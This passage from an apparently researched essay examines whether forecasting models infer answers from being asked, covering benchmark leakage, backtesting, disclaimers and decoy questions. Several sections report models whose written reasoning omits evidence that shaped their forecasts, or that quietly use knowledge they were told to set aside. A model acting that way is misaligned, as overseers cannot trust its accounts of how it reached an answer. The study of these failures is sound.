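This looks very much like a query update, but other results in the paper count against that explanation. Sending Jev all the questions about an item in one request changed its answers no more than repeating the same request did. Asking them together should have removed much of the clue that a single question gives, unless Jev handles each question in isolation. On the same items, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave answers that added up to only 0.71 when Li and colleagues read them from the probabilities it gave to the first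 word of its reply. They also asked whether each label did *not* apply. Qwen's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to less than one when read from the first word, but to slightly more than one when the model wrote them out. An inference about the asker would not obviously lower the sum under one method and raise it under the other.

Renormalising did not help Jev either. When Li and colleagues made its separate answers add up to one, the average difference between them and the answers it gave when choosing among all three labels rose from 0.091 to 0.096.

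People show a pattern similar to Jev's, in that their probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities tend to add up to more than one. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) describes two explanations. Naming the parts of an event may draw attention to them, or noise may distort the judgments. Neither explanation involves the asker's motives.

Chen and Li's *Probability Contracts* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for other causes. They invented 1,000 small worlds and gave the models every count and likelihood needed to calculate the exact answer, so the question itself should have given the models no further information. In one world the correct probability was 0.694, but Jev answered 0.84 to a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when it had to choose between two options. A small version of Qwen did much worse, giving an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to about 1.8 on average.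 Swapping the order of the yes and no options, along with their labels, cut the excess over one from 0.80 to 0.44.

Stronger models pass the simplest of these tests. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models, in separate sessions, about exclusive possibilities such as whether a newspaper is careful or careless. The totals were typically within 0.02 of one. Potash then compared each model's direct answer to a further question, such as whether a factory will close, with the answer implied by its other probabilities:

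P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes | careful) + P(careless) × P(closes | careless)

The two differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, even though their totals were close to one. All the models had instructions to use only the information provided, so a model that obeyed would not have treated the question as a clue.

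## Do questions put to real forecasting systems give away their answers?

The examples of Alice, the mechanic and the doctor are invented, including the figures for how often they ask. Language models that forecast real events have answered thousands of questions with known outcomes, so researchers can check whether the questions themselves predict the answers. Most of the evidence comes from people with a more practical worry, that forecasting tests may overstate how well these models forecast.

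The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. Since this can take months or years, researchers usually *backtest* instead. They choose a past date, try to limit the system to information from before it, and ask about later events whose outcomes they already know.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare such a researcher to a time traveller. Suppose a visitor from 2035 who knows the answer asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040.

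Their other example works the opposite way. In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a birthday she would have reached in 2026. She died in 2022, so researchers could use the question in a backtest in 2025. A forecaster that knows the test is taking place in 2025, and that the researchers already have the answer, can deduce that she died before turning 100.

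Let X be the event that the Queen reaches 100, and A the event that the question appears in a backtest in 2025. P(A | X, K) is 0, because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by then. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0, so by Bayes' rule P(X | A, K) is also 0, however healthy she was in 2021. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*.

They looked for it in published test sets. One set, by Halawi and colleagues, contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8 percent of its questions had resolved early in this way. In another set, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10 percent of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

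Knowing the answers to that many questions would improve a forecaster's average score only slightly. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Getting 3.8 percent of the questions exactly right would lower that to about 0.24, and getting 10 percent exactly right would lower it to 0.225.

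Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if researchers could have confirmed its answer by now, whatever that answer turned out to be. A forecasting system then can't infer anything about the answer from the fact that the question has resolved, although fewer questions qualify.

### Questions written from the news

Forecasting platforms do not supply enough good questions, so some researchers have language models write more from news reports. The model reads about an event and writes a question that someone could supposedly have asked before it happened.

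Dai and colleagues built a set of questions this way, and one asks whether someone in Detroit will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in early November 2024. Someone did, and it is hard to imagine anyone asking the question without having read the report. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the set is this specific, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

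A model that writes questions from news articles can also miss questions that people would have asked beforehand. In 2024, an investor might reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, the answer is zero, but journalists will have stopped writing about it, so the model is unlikely to produce the question.

Dai and colleagues tried to correct the bias by adding similar questions with the opposite answer, as Paleka and others had done for their earlier consistency checks. Even if yes and no answers were perfectly balanced, the query update would still be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a body turning up in a trash can on that block in that fortnight was 1 in 100,000, and that half of the equally specific questions in the set have the answer yes. A forecaster that knew this should answer about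 50 percent, so being asked the question would have a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, compared with 500 for Alice's question about her lottery ticket.

### What a small model learned from the questions alone

To measure how much such questions reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and their answers, then tested it on later ones. Its input was only the question and, for multiple-choice questions, the options, with no news articles. Its original training text also predated the events. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the data so that always giving the same answer would be right 50 percent of the time.

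The paper's main text reports over 80 percent accuracy on Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. Its appendix reports up to 80 percent on their four-option questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the four-option set with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55 percent. DeBERTa scored 55 percent on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and 59 percent on questions from another, Manifold. Most questions on both platforms are yes-or-no, so these scores are probably only a little better than chance.

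A model such as DeBERTa, trained only on the outcomes of questions that people chose to ask, learns P(X | K, A) directly, without an explicit account of who wrote the questions or why.

DeBERTa's accuracy on the news questions doesn't measure only the query update. The wording of an option may give the answer away, and DeBERTa may have learned some ordinary knowledge that belongs in the prior answer, such as that officials seldom resign in any given week. But that knowledge should also have helped with the questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where DeBERTa did much worse. The gap suggests that most of its success on the news questions came from how Dai and colleagues made them.

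Even the source of a question gives some evidence about its answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) describe the test set *FABench* in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. An earlier edition of the test set has two groups of questions posed in March 2026. The answer was yes for 22 percent of the 300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and for 63 percent of the 232 questions that AI systems wrote. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), the answer was yes for 15 percent of 500 questions from four platforms.

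Wang and colleagues convert Brier scores to an index on which a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Answering 22 percent to every Polymarket question, without reading any of them, would score 58.4. The language model Qwen3.8-27B, which read every question but had no access to news, scored 59.1. A forecaster would have to know the 22 percent figure in advance, though it could estimate it well from past markets. The two groups also cover different events, so we cannot infer from the gap between 22 and 63 percent how far any single question should move an answer.

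### Remembered outcomes are a different leak

A backtested model's training text may also describe the outcome if that text runs past the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting. Zhang and Stadie (2026) study this kind of leak in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

A remembered outcome is part of K, so it changes the prior answer regardless of who asks or why. The clue in the question about the Queen comes from A, and a forecaster that had never read of her death could still use it. Search engines can also leak answers through K. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that for 41 percent of questions, Google searches restricted to earlier dates still returned a page revealing the answer.

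Researchers often test whether a model remembers outcomes by comparing its scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training ended, and four still did better on the earlier ones. The models could not have remembered those outcomes, but they legitimately knew more about the period just after their training than about later months.

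For a cleaner measurement, they trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from the second copy's articles. After training on 64 articles about a question, the first copy's Brier score was 0.063 better than the second's. Both copies answered the same questions, so anything the questions gave away should largely cancel out.

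Zhang and Stadie found a sign of remembered outcomes in one commercial model, GPT-5.5. Its advantage over forecasts that related models had made before the events was 0.078 larger just before its training cutoff than just after. They found no significant sign of remembered outcomes at the training cutoffs of three other leading models. Logical leakage could still raise a score corrected for memory in this way, because a model that doesn't remember the outcome can still deduce it from the question.

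The experiment also bears on the choice of questions, because the first copy learned the usual answer to a certain kind of question as well as the answers to particular ones. Of the outcomes in its articles, 83 percent were "no", and it began to lean towards "no" in general, which hurt its scores on later questions.

### How newer question sets are filtered

Question sets built since late 2025 have stricter filters, but these remove some clues to the answer better than others. For *OpenForesight*, a training set described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* by Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), a language model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60 percent as invalid and chose the best question from each article. Over 40 percent of the chosen questions contained the answer word for word, although the instructions forbade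 this. The second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search caught the rest. After further cuts, about 52,000 questions remained.

This removes clues in the wording, but each question still exists because a journalist reported an event. One question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. It avoids the bias towards yes that affected Dai and colleagues' questions because it doesn't name a candidate, but it still reveals that parliament will confirm somebody by that date.

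Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) filter more strictly in *FutureSim*, keeping only 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles. They use a model with web access to find the earliest date on which someone could have worked out each answer. One discarded question was which country, alongside the United States, health officials would review at a meeting on measles in April 2026. By the model's estimate, public evidence had already pointed to Mexico the previous November.

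They also discard questions that models can answer confidently from much older news, which may introduce a new clue. Suppose a strong favourite is running for office. Models will predict a win early, so they discard the question if the favourite wins and keep it if the favourite loses. A forecaster that knew about this filter should trust favourites less than usual. The four best models all got 229 of the 330 questions wrong, which fits this explanation, but open-ended questions about the future are difficult anyway.

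The main edition of *FABench* comes closer to choosing questions without regard to their outcomes. Its AI systems look for upcoming events in calendars and news from before July 1, 2026, and a fixed rule sets any threshold. One question, for example, is whether Britain's economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 percent first reported for the first quarter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in other subjects came from systems that could see the outcomes.

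A question's inclusion in a set of questions can still give away its answer. One sample question asks whether GPT-6 will come out by September 30, 2026, but the set includes only Polymarket questions that had resolved by September 16. The question could not have resolved to "no" for another two weeks, so it could hardly have been included unless the answer was yes.

Writing questions before anyone knows the outcome solves that problem, but those questions are still evidence of what their writers believed. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives instructions for adjusting a question until a reasonable forecaster would probably answer between 5 and 95 percent, and ideally between 30 and 70. An oracle about to answer 99.9 percent to such a question would have some reason to reconsider.

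### From test questions to users' questions

DeBERTa's results show that some sets of questions contain a lot of information about their answers and that even a weak model can learn to use it. They do not show whether a general-purpose model uses such information when a user asks it a question. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any forecaster's reported performance.

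Users' questions should also usually reveal less. The person who wrote the trash-can question knew the answer, but a doctor asking about a patient knows only the symptoms. DeBERTa could also learn from thousands of resolved questions from the same source, which a model answering a stranger can't do.

Some evidence suggests that leading models gain little from the question alone. On the main *FABench* set, 62 percent of the answers were yes, so a constant forecast of 62 percent would score about 51.5 on Wang and colleagues' index. The best model without access to news, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 55.0. That advantage of about 3.5 points includes the benefit of what it knew about the world and of anything it inferred from being asked, though mistakes elsewhere could have hidden a larger benefit. But these questions had gone through filters meant to remove clues to the answers.

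The closest thing to evidence that larger models learn such shortcuts comes from a training experiment by Chandak and colleagues. The language model Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting when they trained it on 30,000 unfiltered questions. After they removed the leaked answers, training on the same number of questions improved it. They suggest that the first model may have learned shortcuts that would not work on cleaner questions. Those shortcuts were probably in the wording, so the model could have used them without inferring why someone was asking.

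No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a forecasting model changes its answer because a user chose to ask. Reading the model's reasoning would not be enough to find out, because that reasoning may be incomplete. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that a model's written reasoning can leave out the evidence that changed its forecast. A model could therefore raise its estimate because someone had asked, but attribute the increase entirely to the news it had read.

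## Does a disclaimer in the question reduce the update?

Alice could have told Bob not to read anything into her question. *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* considers adding a disclaimer like this to the query: "hey I'm just probing you, please don't update on that query". According to the post, the disclaimer might shrink the update a little, but the oracle would still update somewhat, because people may add it precisely when they have a particular reason to want the answer.

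This objection assumes that the disclaimer is just more evidence about the asker. But a disclaimer can also be an instruction to report a different number, and the objection is much weaker in that case.

### The disclaimer as a clue

Suppose 10 percent of engines will fail this year, and mechanics ask an oracle about half of those but only 5 percent of the others. Mechanics are then 10 times as likely to ask about an engine that will fail as about one that won't, so the likelihood ratio of a question is 10. Out of 1,000 engines, they ask about 50 of the 100 that will fail and 45 of the 900 that won't, so the oracle puts the probability that an engine it is asked about will fail at 50/95, or about 53 percent.

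Now let D be the event that the mechanic adds a disclaimer. An oracle that treats the disclaimer as evidence conditions on A and D together, which adds another ratio to Bayes' rule:

odds after question and disclaimer = prior odds × [P(A | X, K) / P(A | not-X, K)] × [P(D | A, X, K) / P(D | A, not-X, K)]

The last bracket compares how often askers add the disclaimer when X is true with how often they add it when X is false. Suppose mechanics add it to 20 percent of their questions about engines that will fail and 60 percent of their questions about engines that won't. The oracle then hears it in 10 questions about failing engines and 27 about sound ones, so it answers 10/37, or 27 percent. Other habits give very different answers:

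| Share adding it when the engine will fail | Share adding it when it won't | Answer with disclaimer | Answer without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% | 53% |
| 60% | 20% | 77% | 36% |
| 6% | 60% | 10% | 72% |

Mechanics don't know which engines will fail, but their use of disclaimers can still differ between engines that will fail and engines that won't. If trainees practise on sound engines and say so, the disclaimer is evidence that the engine is sound. But a mechanic who has heard a knock also has good reason to add a disclaimer, to get a neutral baseline to combine with what they heard. If mechanics like that write most of the disclaimers, the answer rises to 77 percent. The post is therefore a little too optimistic in allowing only for a decrease.

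The update disappears only if a question with a disclaimer is equally likely whether or not the engine will fail:

P(A and D | X, K) = P(A and D | not-X, K)

The question alone has a likelihood ratio of 10, so the disclaimer's own ratio must be exactly 1/10 to cancel the update, as in the last row of the table, and nothing about ordinary askers makes that ratio likely.

Once some mechanics add disclaimers, leaving one out becomes evidence too. The oracle's average answer across all 95 questions is 53 percent in every row, because 50 of the 95 engines will fail whatever the mechanics write. As evidence, a disclaimer can therefore lower the answer for some askers only by raising it for others. If a manual required every mechanic to add a disclaimer, the disclaimer would not lower anyone's answer.

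"I'm just probing you" is also a factual claim. If the mechanic really did pick the engine at random, the question gives the oracle no information about the engine. But the oracle can't observe how the mechanic picked it, so it has to estimate how often people who write those words mean them. Its update therefore still depends on the same ratio.

Philosophers of language disagree about a related question, whether a speaker can cancel what a remark implies by adding that they don't mean it. Paul Grice held that they can. In Weiner's counterexample, a passenger standing on a crowded train tells someone sprawled across two seats that she is curious whether it would be physically possible for them to make room. She adds that she isn't saying they should and is just curious, but she is still hinting that they should. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* (2013) defends Grice against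 such cases. Even if the defence succeeds, it concerns what a speaker means, and Bob raised his estimate even though Alice never meant to tell him that she had won.

### The disclaimer as an instruction

A commenter on the post suggests that Alice ask Bob what probability he would have estimated "before I asked you this question". The post's author replies that the objection to disclaimers already covers this.

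It doesn't, because the reader has changed what Bob has to report. The objection shows that P(X | K, A, D) can differ from P(X | K), which matters if Alice wants Bob's current opinion, but she is now asking for P(X | K). Her odd phrasing may convince him that she has won, but he can still truthfully answer one in a million, just as someone who has seen the final score can say what odds the bookmakers offered before the match.

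This works only if the oracle can compute the prior answer and will report it. Bob can compute it, because he started by dividing one by the number of tickets and adjusted the result afterwards. DeBERTa, the small model that learned to answer forecasting questions from the questions alone, had no such earlier figure because its training gave it P(X | K, A) directly. A more capable model might work out the prior answer, but it could also guess badly at what it would have thought.

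An oracle that can compute the prior answer may still have been trained not to give it. Suppose its developers reward it only for accurate forecasts. On the 95 engines that mechanics ask about, an oracle that always answers 53 percent has an average Brier score of about 0.25 (lower is better), while one that follows the instruction and answers 10 percent scores 0.43. Such training would teach the oracle to disregard the instruction, unless the developers scored its answers differently when a question contained the instruction.

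### Choosing the words

Even if an oracle is willing to follow a disclaimer, the wording must identify the right probability. "Before I asked" refers to the prior probability of failure, which is 10 percent. "If I had not asked" can be read as an instruction to condition on the absence of a question, which is also evidence. Of the 905 engines that nobody asks about, 50 will fail, so an oracle that reads the phrase this way will answer 5.5 percent.

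The disclaimer "before I asked you this question" can also remove too much. Suppose a doctor includes a patient's age, fever and blood pressure in the question itself. Taken literally, the disclaimer tells the oracle to ignore those details, but she wants it to use them and ignore only her decision to ask. The disclaimer can also remove too little. If she asked about the same patient an hour ago, that earlier question is part of K, and the oracle may already have drawn conclusions from it.

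For the regulator whose inquiries leak, the oracle's probability that the bank will fail rose from 1.1 percent before the question to 11 percent after it. If the regulator asks for the earlier figure, the answer leaves out most of the damage that the leak may do. A better instruction would be to answer as if the regulator had picked the bank at random and the inquiry had still leaked, which gives about 3 percent.

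An asker could also request both numbers, one that takes the question into account and one that doesn't. The doctor who double-counted her patient's symptom could use them to work out the factor by which the oracle had raised its odds because she asked, which she needed to correct its answer. She would still have to trust that the oracle had computed both numbers honestly and correctly.

### Telling models to forget what they remember

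Nobody seems to have measured how much an instruction reduces a query update in a language model. The nearest large experiment, in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can ignore a different kind of knowledge, namely everything after a given date. Researchers who backtest forecasting models often tell them to do this.

Li and colleagues gave nine models up to 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so no model could have seen the answers. The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model that followed this instruction should do equally well on both groups.

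The models did better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores between these questions and the others. By subject, the share ranged from 91 percent for business to 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for a model to set aside.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well made little difference. When answering directly, the three models trained specifically to reason had larger remaining gaps than the other six (0.086 against 0.064). An automated check found no reference to forbidden later events in 98.8 percent of their written reasoning, against 98.2 percent for the other models. That difference is tiny, and three models are too few to say much about reasoning models in general. More importantly, nearly all the reasoning appeared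 to leave out forbidden knowledge, but the forecasts still benefited from it.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 100 percent, citing ratifications by Turkey and Hungary that it was supposed to treat as unknown. When asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025, its training data did not include the outcome. It assumed about one signing a month and gave a probability of 67 percent, but the forecast was wrong.

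### Was the gap really memory?

To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues looked at the predictions human forecasters on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question. The forecasters' Brier scores were 0.232 on the earlier group and 0.243 on the later one, so people found the two about equally difficult.

This isn't conclusive, because the human forecasters could read the news up to the day they answered, while a model that followed the instruction had to forecast everything from the start of 2023. Events in 2025 are much further from that date than events in 2023, so some gap should remain even if the model follows the instruction perfectly.

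The cross-model check avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions. If the questions had simply been hard, both models should have scored badly. GPT-5.1's training ended in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended a few months later. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. DeepSeek therefore had an advantage only where it might have remembered the outcomes.

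The check compares only two models. The paper also gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so some of the outcomes may have come after its training data ends. DeepSeek's training data would also have included more news from late 2024, which could have improved its forecasts even if it had memorized none of the answers. Scores alone cannot rule this out, as Zhang and Stadie proved.

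Whether DeepSeek used background news or remembered answers matters less for judging obedience, though. The instruction ruled out everything after the start of 2023, so using background news from late 2024 would also break it. Zhang and Stadie's proof is a stronger objection to treating the whole gap as remembered answers.

Zhang and Stadie's measurements also raise doubts about how large the effect of memory was. Li and colleagues report that Brier scores worsened abruptly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhang and Stadie allowed for the difficulty of the questions and found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4, although their tests could have reliably detected jumps of 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. The two papers used different questions and mostly different models, so this isn't a failed replication, but jumps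 as large as those Li and colleagues report may partly reflect other differences between quarters.

### Better instructions and training

Nobody appears to have repeated the simulated-ignorance experiment exactly, but related work suggests that compliance depends heavily on the task and the wording. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models told to adopt an earlier cutoff answered direct questions about later facts as instructed about 82.5 percent of the time, but only 19.2 percent of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For instance, a model told that its cutoff is in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. If it says 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, even though the question doesn't mention it.

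Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. With one version of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72 percent of the time and the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 only 15 percent. This result may not contradict the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found, because the two experiments measure different things. Gao and colleagues counted a success when the model switched to the other answer, but a forecaster can avoid stating a forbidden fact and still let it shift a probability from 60 to 80 percent.

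In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved compliance by having the model restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering. This raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on the indirect questions from 51 to 65 percent. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, possibly because the model recalled later events while reasoning and then used them. The best combination of methods still failed on about a third of these questions.

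Training can do more than wording to keep later information out of a forecast. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two language models to list dated evidence for each prediction. The model produced several answers to each problem, and the training rewarded accuracy only if none of them cited something from after the cutoff. Otherwise, it rewarded only the avoidance of such citations. Across tasks involving stocks, athletes' salaries and court cases, leakage fell from 2–13 percent to 0.6–3.7 percent. But this measure counts forbidden claims in what the model writes, and Li and colleagues found that later knowledge can affect a forecast even when the written reasoning contains no such claims. The trained models may therefore still use some later knowledge without citing it.

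Models act on a stated date much more readily than they disregard what they know came after it. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models economic data from one month but labelled it with a date five and a half years away. When the false date fell in a crisis, the models tended to predict worse outcomes. All six of the newest models showed this effect. This suggests that stating a premise, such as "assume I picked this engine at random", might work better than forbidding an inference. That is only a guess, since Jia tested dates and not reasons for asking.

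### Ignoring the outcome and ignoring the question

All these experiments concern what a model learned in training about later events. None tests whether a model can ignore the fact that someone asked the question, which could be easier or harder. A remembered election result may affect the model's answer without any deliberate step, and the model may be unable to tell how. If a model reasons explicitly about its asker, updating on the question may be a separate step that it can leave out. But if a model has learned from its training data which questions tend to have the answer yes, that influence may be at least as hard to remove as the memory of an election result.

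A disclaimer might also cause the update it is meant to prevent, because Bob may not have wondered why Alice was asking until she told him not to think about it.

Experiments on people offer some support for this worry. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 participants short scenarios with two possible outcomes. When participants could see the actual outcome on the page but were told to answer as if they didn't know it, they gave it an average probability of 58.9 percent, compared with 49.8 percent among those who had not learned it. The participants who knew the outcome then judged the same scenario again without the outcome on the page, and their average fell to 49.2 percent.

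So the participants could set the knowledge aside. Salmen and colleagues suggest that they took the prominent display of the outcome as a sign that it was relevant, and that telling them to ignore it may have reinforced that impression. However, the second page also reminded them not to use the outcome, so the instruction did not always do harm.

### Ignoring part of the prompt

The closest test of a disclaimer comes from work on bias, where the information to ignore is in the prompt rather than the model's memory. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario calls for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answers when the scenario gave the person's race and gender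 with its answer when they removed both. This showed what the model would have said without the information.

They measured the difference in log odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by about 2.7. In one of several instructions they tried, they asked the model what it would have decided if it didn't know the person's race or gender. This is very close to asking what Bob would have said before Alice asked.

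| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from blind answer | GPT-4.1: average distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the models' preferences for particular groups, but they moved the answers further from the ones the models gave when they really lacked the information. The "if you didn't know" wording moved them furthest. It made the models much more likely to say yes in general, including in cases where they would have said no without the information. Part of the error therefore came from the instruction itself, which changed the answers in ways that had little to do with race or gender.

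In another experiment, Christian and Mazor asked the models to take sides in 60 disputes in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 normally leaned towards the user, but when they told it not to be biased in the user's favour, it leaned significantly the other way. An oracle could overcorrect for a question in the same way, answering 3 percent when its probability before reading the question was 10 percent, and the asker could not easily tell.

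These results come from two old models that had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first. They may not apply to a current model that can reason at length about a probability. But other studies have also found that telling a model to disregard something doesn't reliably work. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), telling models to ignore irrelevant details in a moral problem did not consistently reduce the effect of those details, and for some models it increased it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), telling models to treat certain language in a tool's description as cosmetic did not stop that language from affecting what two of the four models reported about their own state.

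Christian and Mazor got much better results by letting the model send a version of the scenario without race or gender to a fresh copy of itself. The copy didn't have to imagine not knowing these details, because they weren't in its prompt. When the model received the copy's answer, it usually adopted it, and its final decisions no longer significantly favoured any group.

An oracle can't use this method to avoid the query update entirely. It could hide the asker's name, phrasing and earlier questions from a fresh copy, which would remove any clues they contain. But to find out how likely the engine is to fail, it has to give the copy a question about the engine, and the copy may treat the fact that it was asked as evidence.

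## Can a question be asked so that it carries no information?

The oracle has to receive some question about the engine, but the asker can try to make that question equally likely whether or not X is true, so that it carries no information about X. The asker might come close by sending other questions along with the real one, or by giving up the choice of when to ask.

### A thousand random questions

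A reader commenting on *The Observer Effect for belief measurement* suggests mixing the real question with a thousand random ones. The reader argues that if the oracle knows any given question has a 99.9 percent chance of being random, it learns almost nothing from being asked. The post's author sees no obvious way for this to fail, except perhaps with an extremely smart oracle that could predict which question the asker cares about.

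How well it works depends on more than the number of decoys. Let r be the share of questions that are real. Let p1 be the probability that a real question is this one if X is true, and p0 the same probability if X is false. Let q be the probability that a decoy is this one, which is the same in both cases if the asker picks decoys without regard to X. Looking at one question at a time, the likelihood ratio is then:

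[r·p1 + (1 − r)·q] / [r·p0 + (1 − r)·q]

Suppose p1 is 0.5 and p0 is 0.001 for the question about Alice's lottery ticket, so the ratio without decoys is 500. She then makes only one question in a thousand real and draws the decoys from a list of 1,000 questions that includes the one about her ticket, so q is 0.001. The numerator is now about 0.0015 and the denominator about 0.001, so the ratio is about 1.5. Bob's answer drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 1.5 in a million.

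The same number of decoys is much less effective for a more unusual question. Suppose p1 is still 0.5, but p0 is only 0.000001, because hardly anyone would think to ask it unless X were true. The ratio without decoys is 500,000. If the asker draws decoys from a list of a million questions, q is also 0.000001, and the ratio falls only to about 500, as large as Alice's ratio without decoys.

In both examples p0 equals q, so the ratio with decoys simplifies to 1 + r(L − 1), where L is the ratio without them. Making one question in a thousand real therefore removes 99.9 percent of the excess over 1. This reduces a ratio of 500 to about 1.5, but a ratio of 500,000 only to about 501. To get the stranger question down to 1.5, the asker would need about a million questions for every real one.

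Decoys also have to include the question of interest fairly often. If Alice drew her decoys from a list of a million questions, her ratio would fall only from 500 to about 250. Even if Bob sees hundreds of questions about rainfall in Peru, he has little reason to think that a question about Alice's ticket was random.

So decoys must resemble the questions people really ask, but the asker shouldn't choose them to match the question she has in mind today. Suppose a regulator is worried about one bank and hides this by also asking about nine others in the same town. The oracle can't tell which bank prompted the questions, but if regulators tend to take an interest in a town when its main employer is closing, the oracle should raise its estimate of the risk for all ten. The decoys now depend on the state of the world, so q is no longer the same whether X is true or false.

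*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes decoys of this sort for AI research agents. Alongside each real prompt, the system runs others on the same topic with a different framing or purpose, to confuse anyone watching which websites the agent visits. More decoys generally helped, and five, the largest number reported, helped most. That may be enough for privacy, but an oracle could still learn from the topic, since the decoys share it with the real prompt.

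### Decoys that fooled nobody

TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends fake searches to make it harder for a search engine to profile the user. Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested it with the searches of 60 people, from logs published by the internet company AOL. They trained standard classifiers on two months of each person's searches, then mixed the next month's searches with decoys. On average, the classifiers picked out 48.88 percent of the real searches and mistook only 0.02 percent of the decoys for real ones. The share of real searches they found ranged from under 10 percent for some people to 100 percent for others.

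If Bob could sort Alice's questions that well, she would lose most of her protection. Out of 1,000 questions, he would flag the real one about half the time, along with an average of 0.2 decoys, so a flagged question would have about a 71 percent chance of being real. Setting r to 0.71 in the formula brings the ratio for her ticket back up to about 355.

This comparison is a little unfair to decoys. The AOL searches dated from 2006, and TrackMeNot took many of its decoys from later news, which may have made them easier to spot. Peddinti and Saxena argue, however, that most searches aren't tied to a particular time. An oracle also may not have two months of the asker's past questions. Still, simple classifiers in *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) distinguished TrackMeNot's decoys from AOL searches with 72 to 84 percent accuracy. A language model could probably write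 more convincing decoys.

### The price of hiding

Even perfect decoys require the asker to pose many questions. The post notes that only one answer in a thousand is useful, and that a full distribution would take a thousand questions for each hypothesis. Ten hypotheses would need 10,000 questions. Asking about them in every possible order, as the author had earlier suggested, would need over 36 million.

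Telling the oracle about the decoys without sending them would take less work, but the oracle would have to judge whether the statement was true, as with any other disclaimer.

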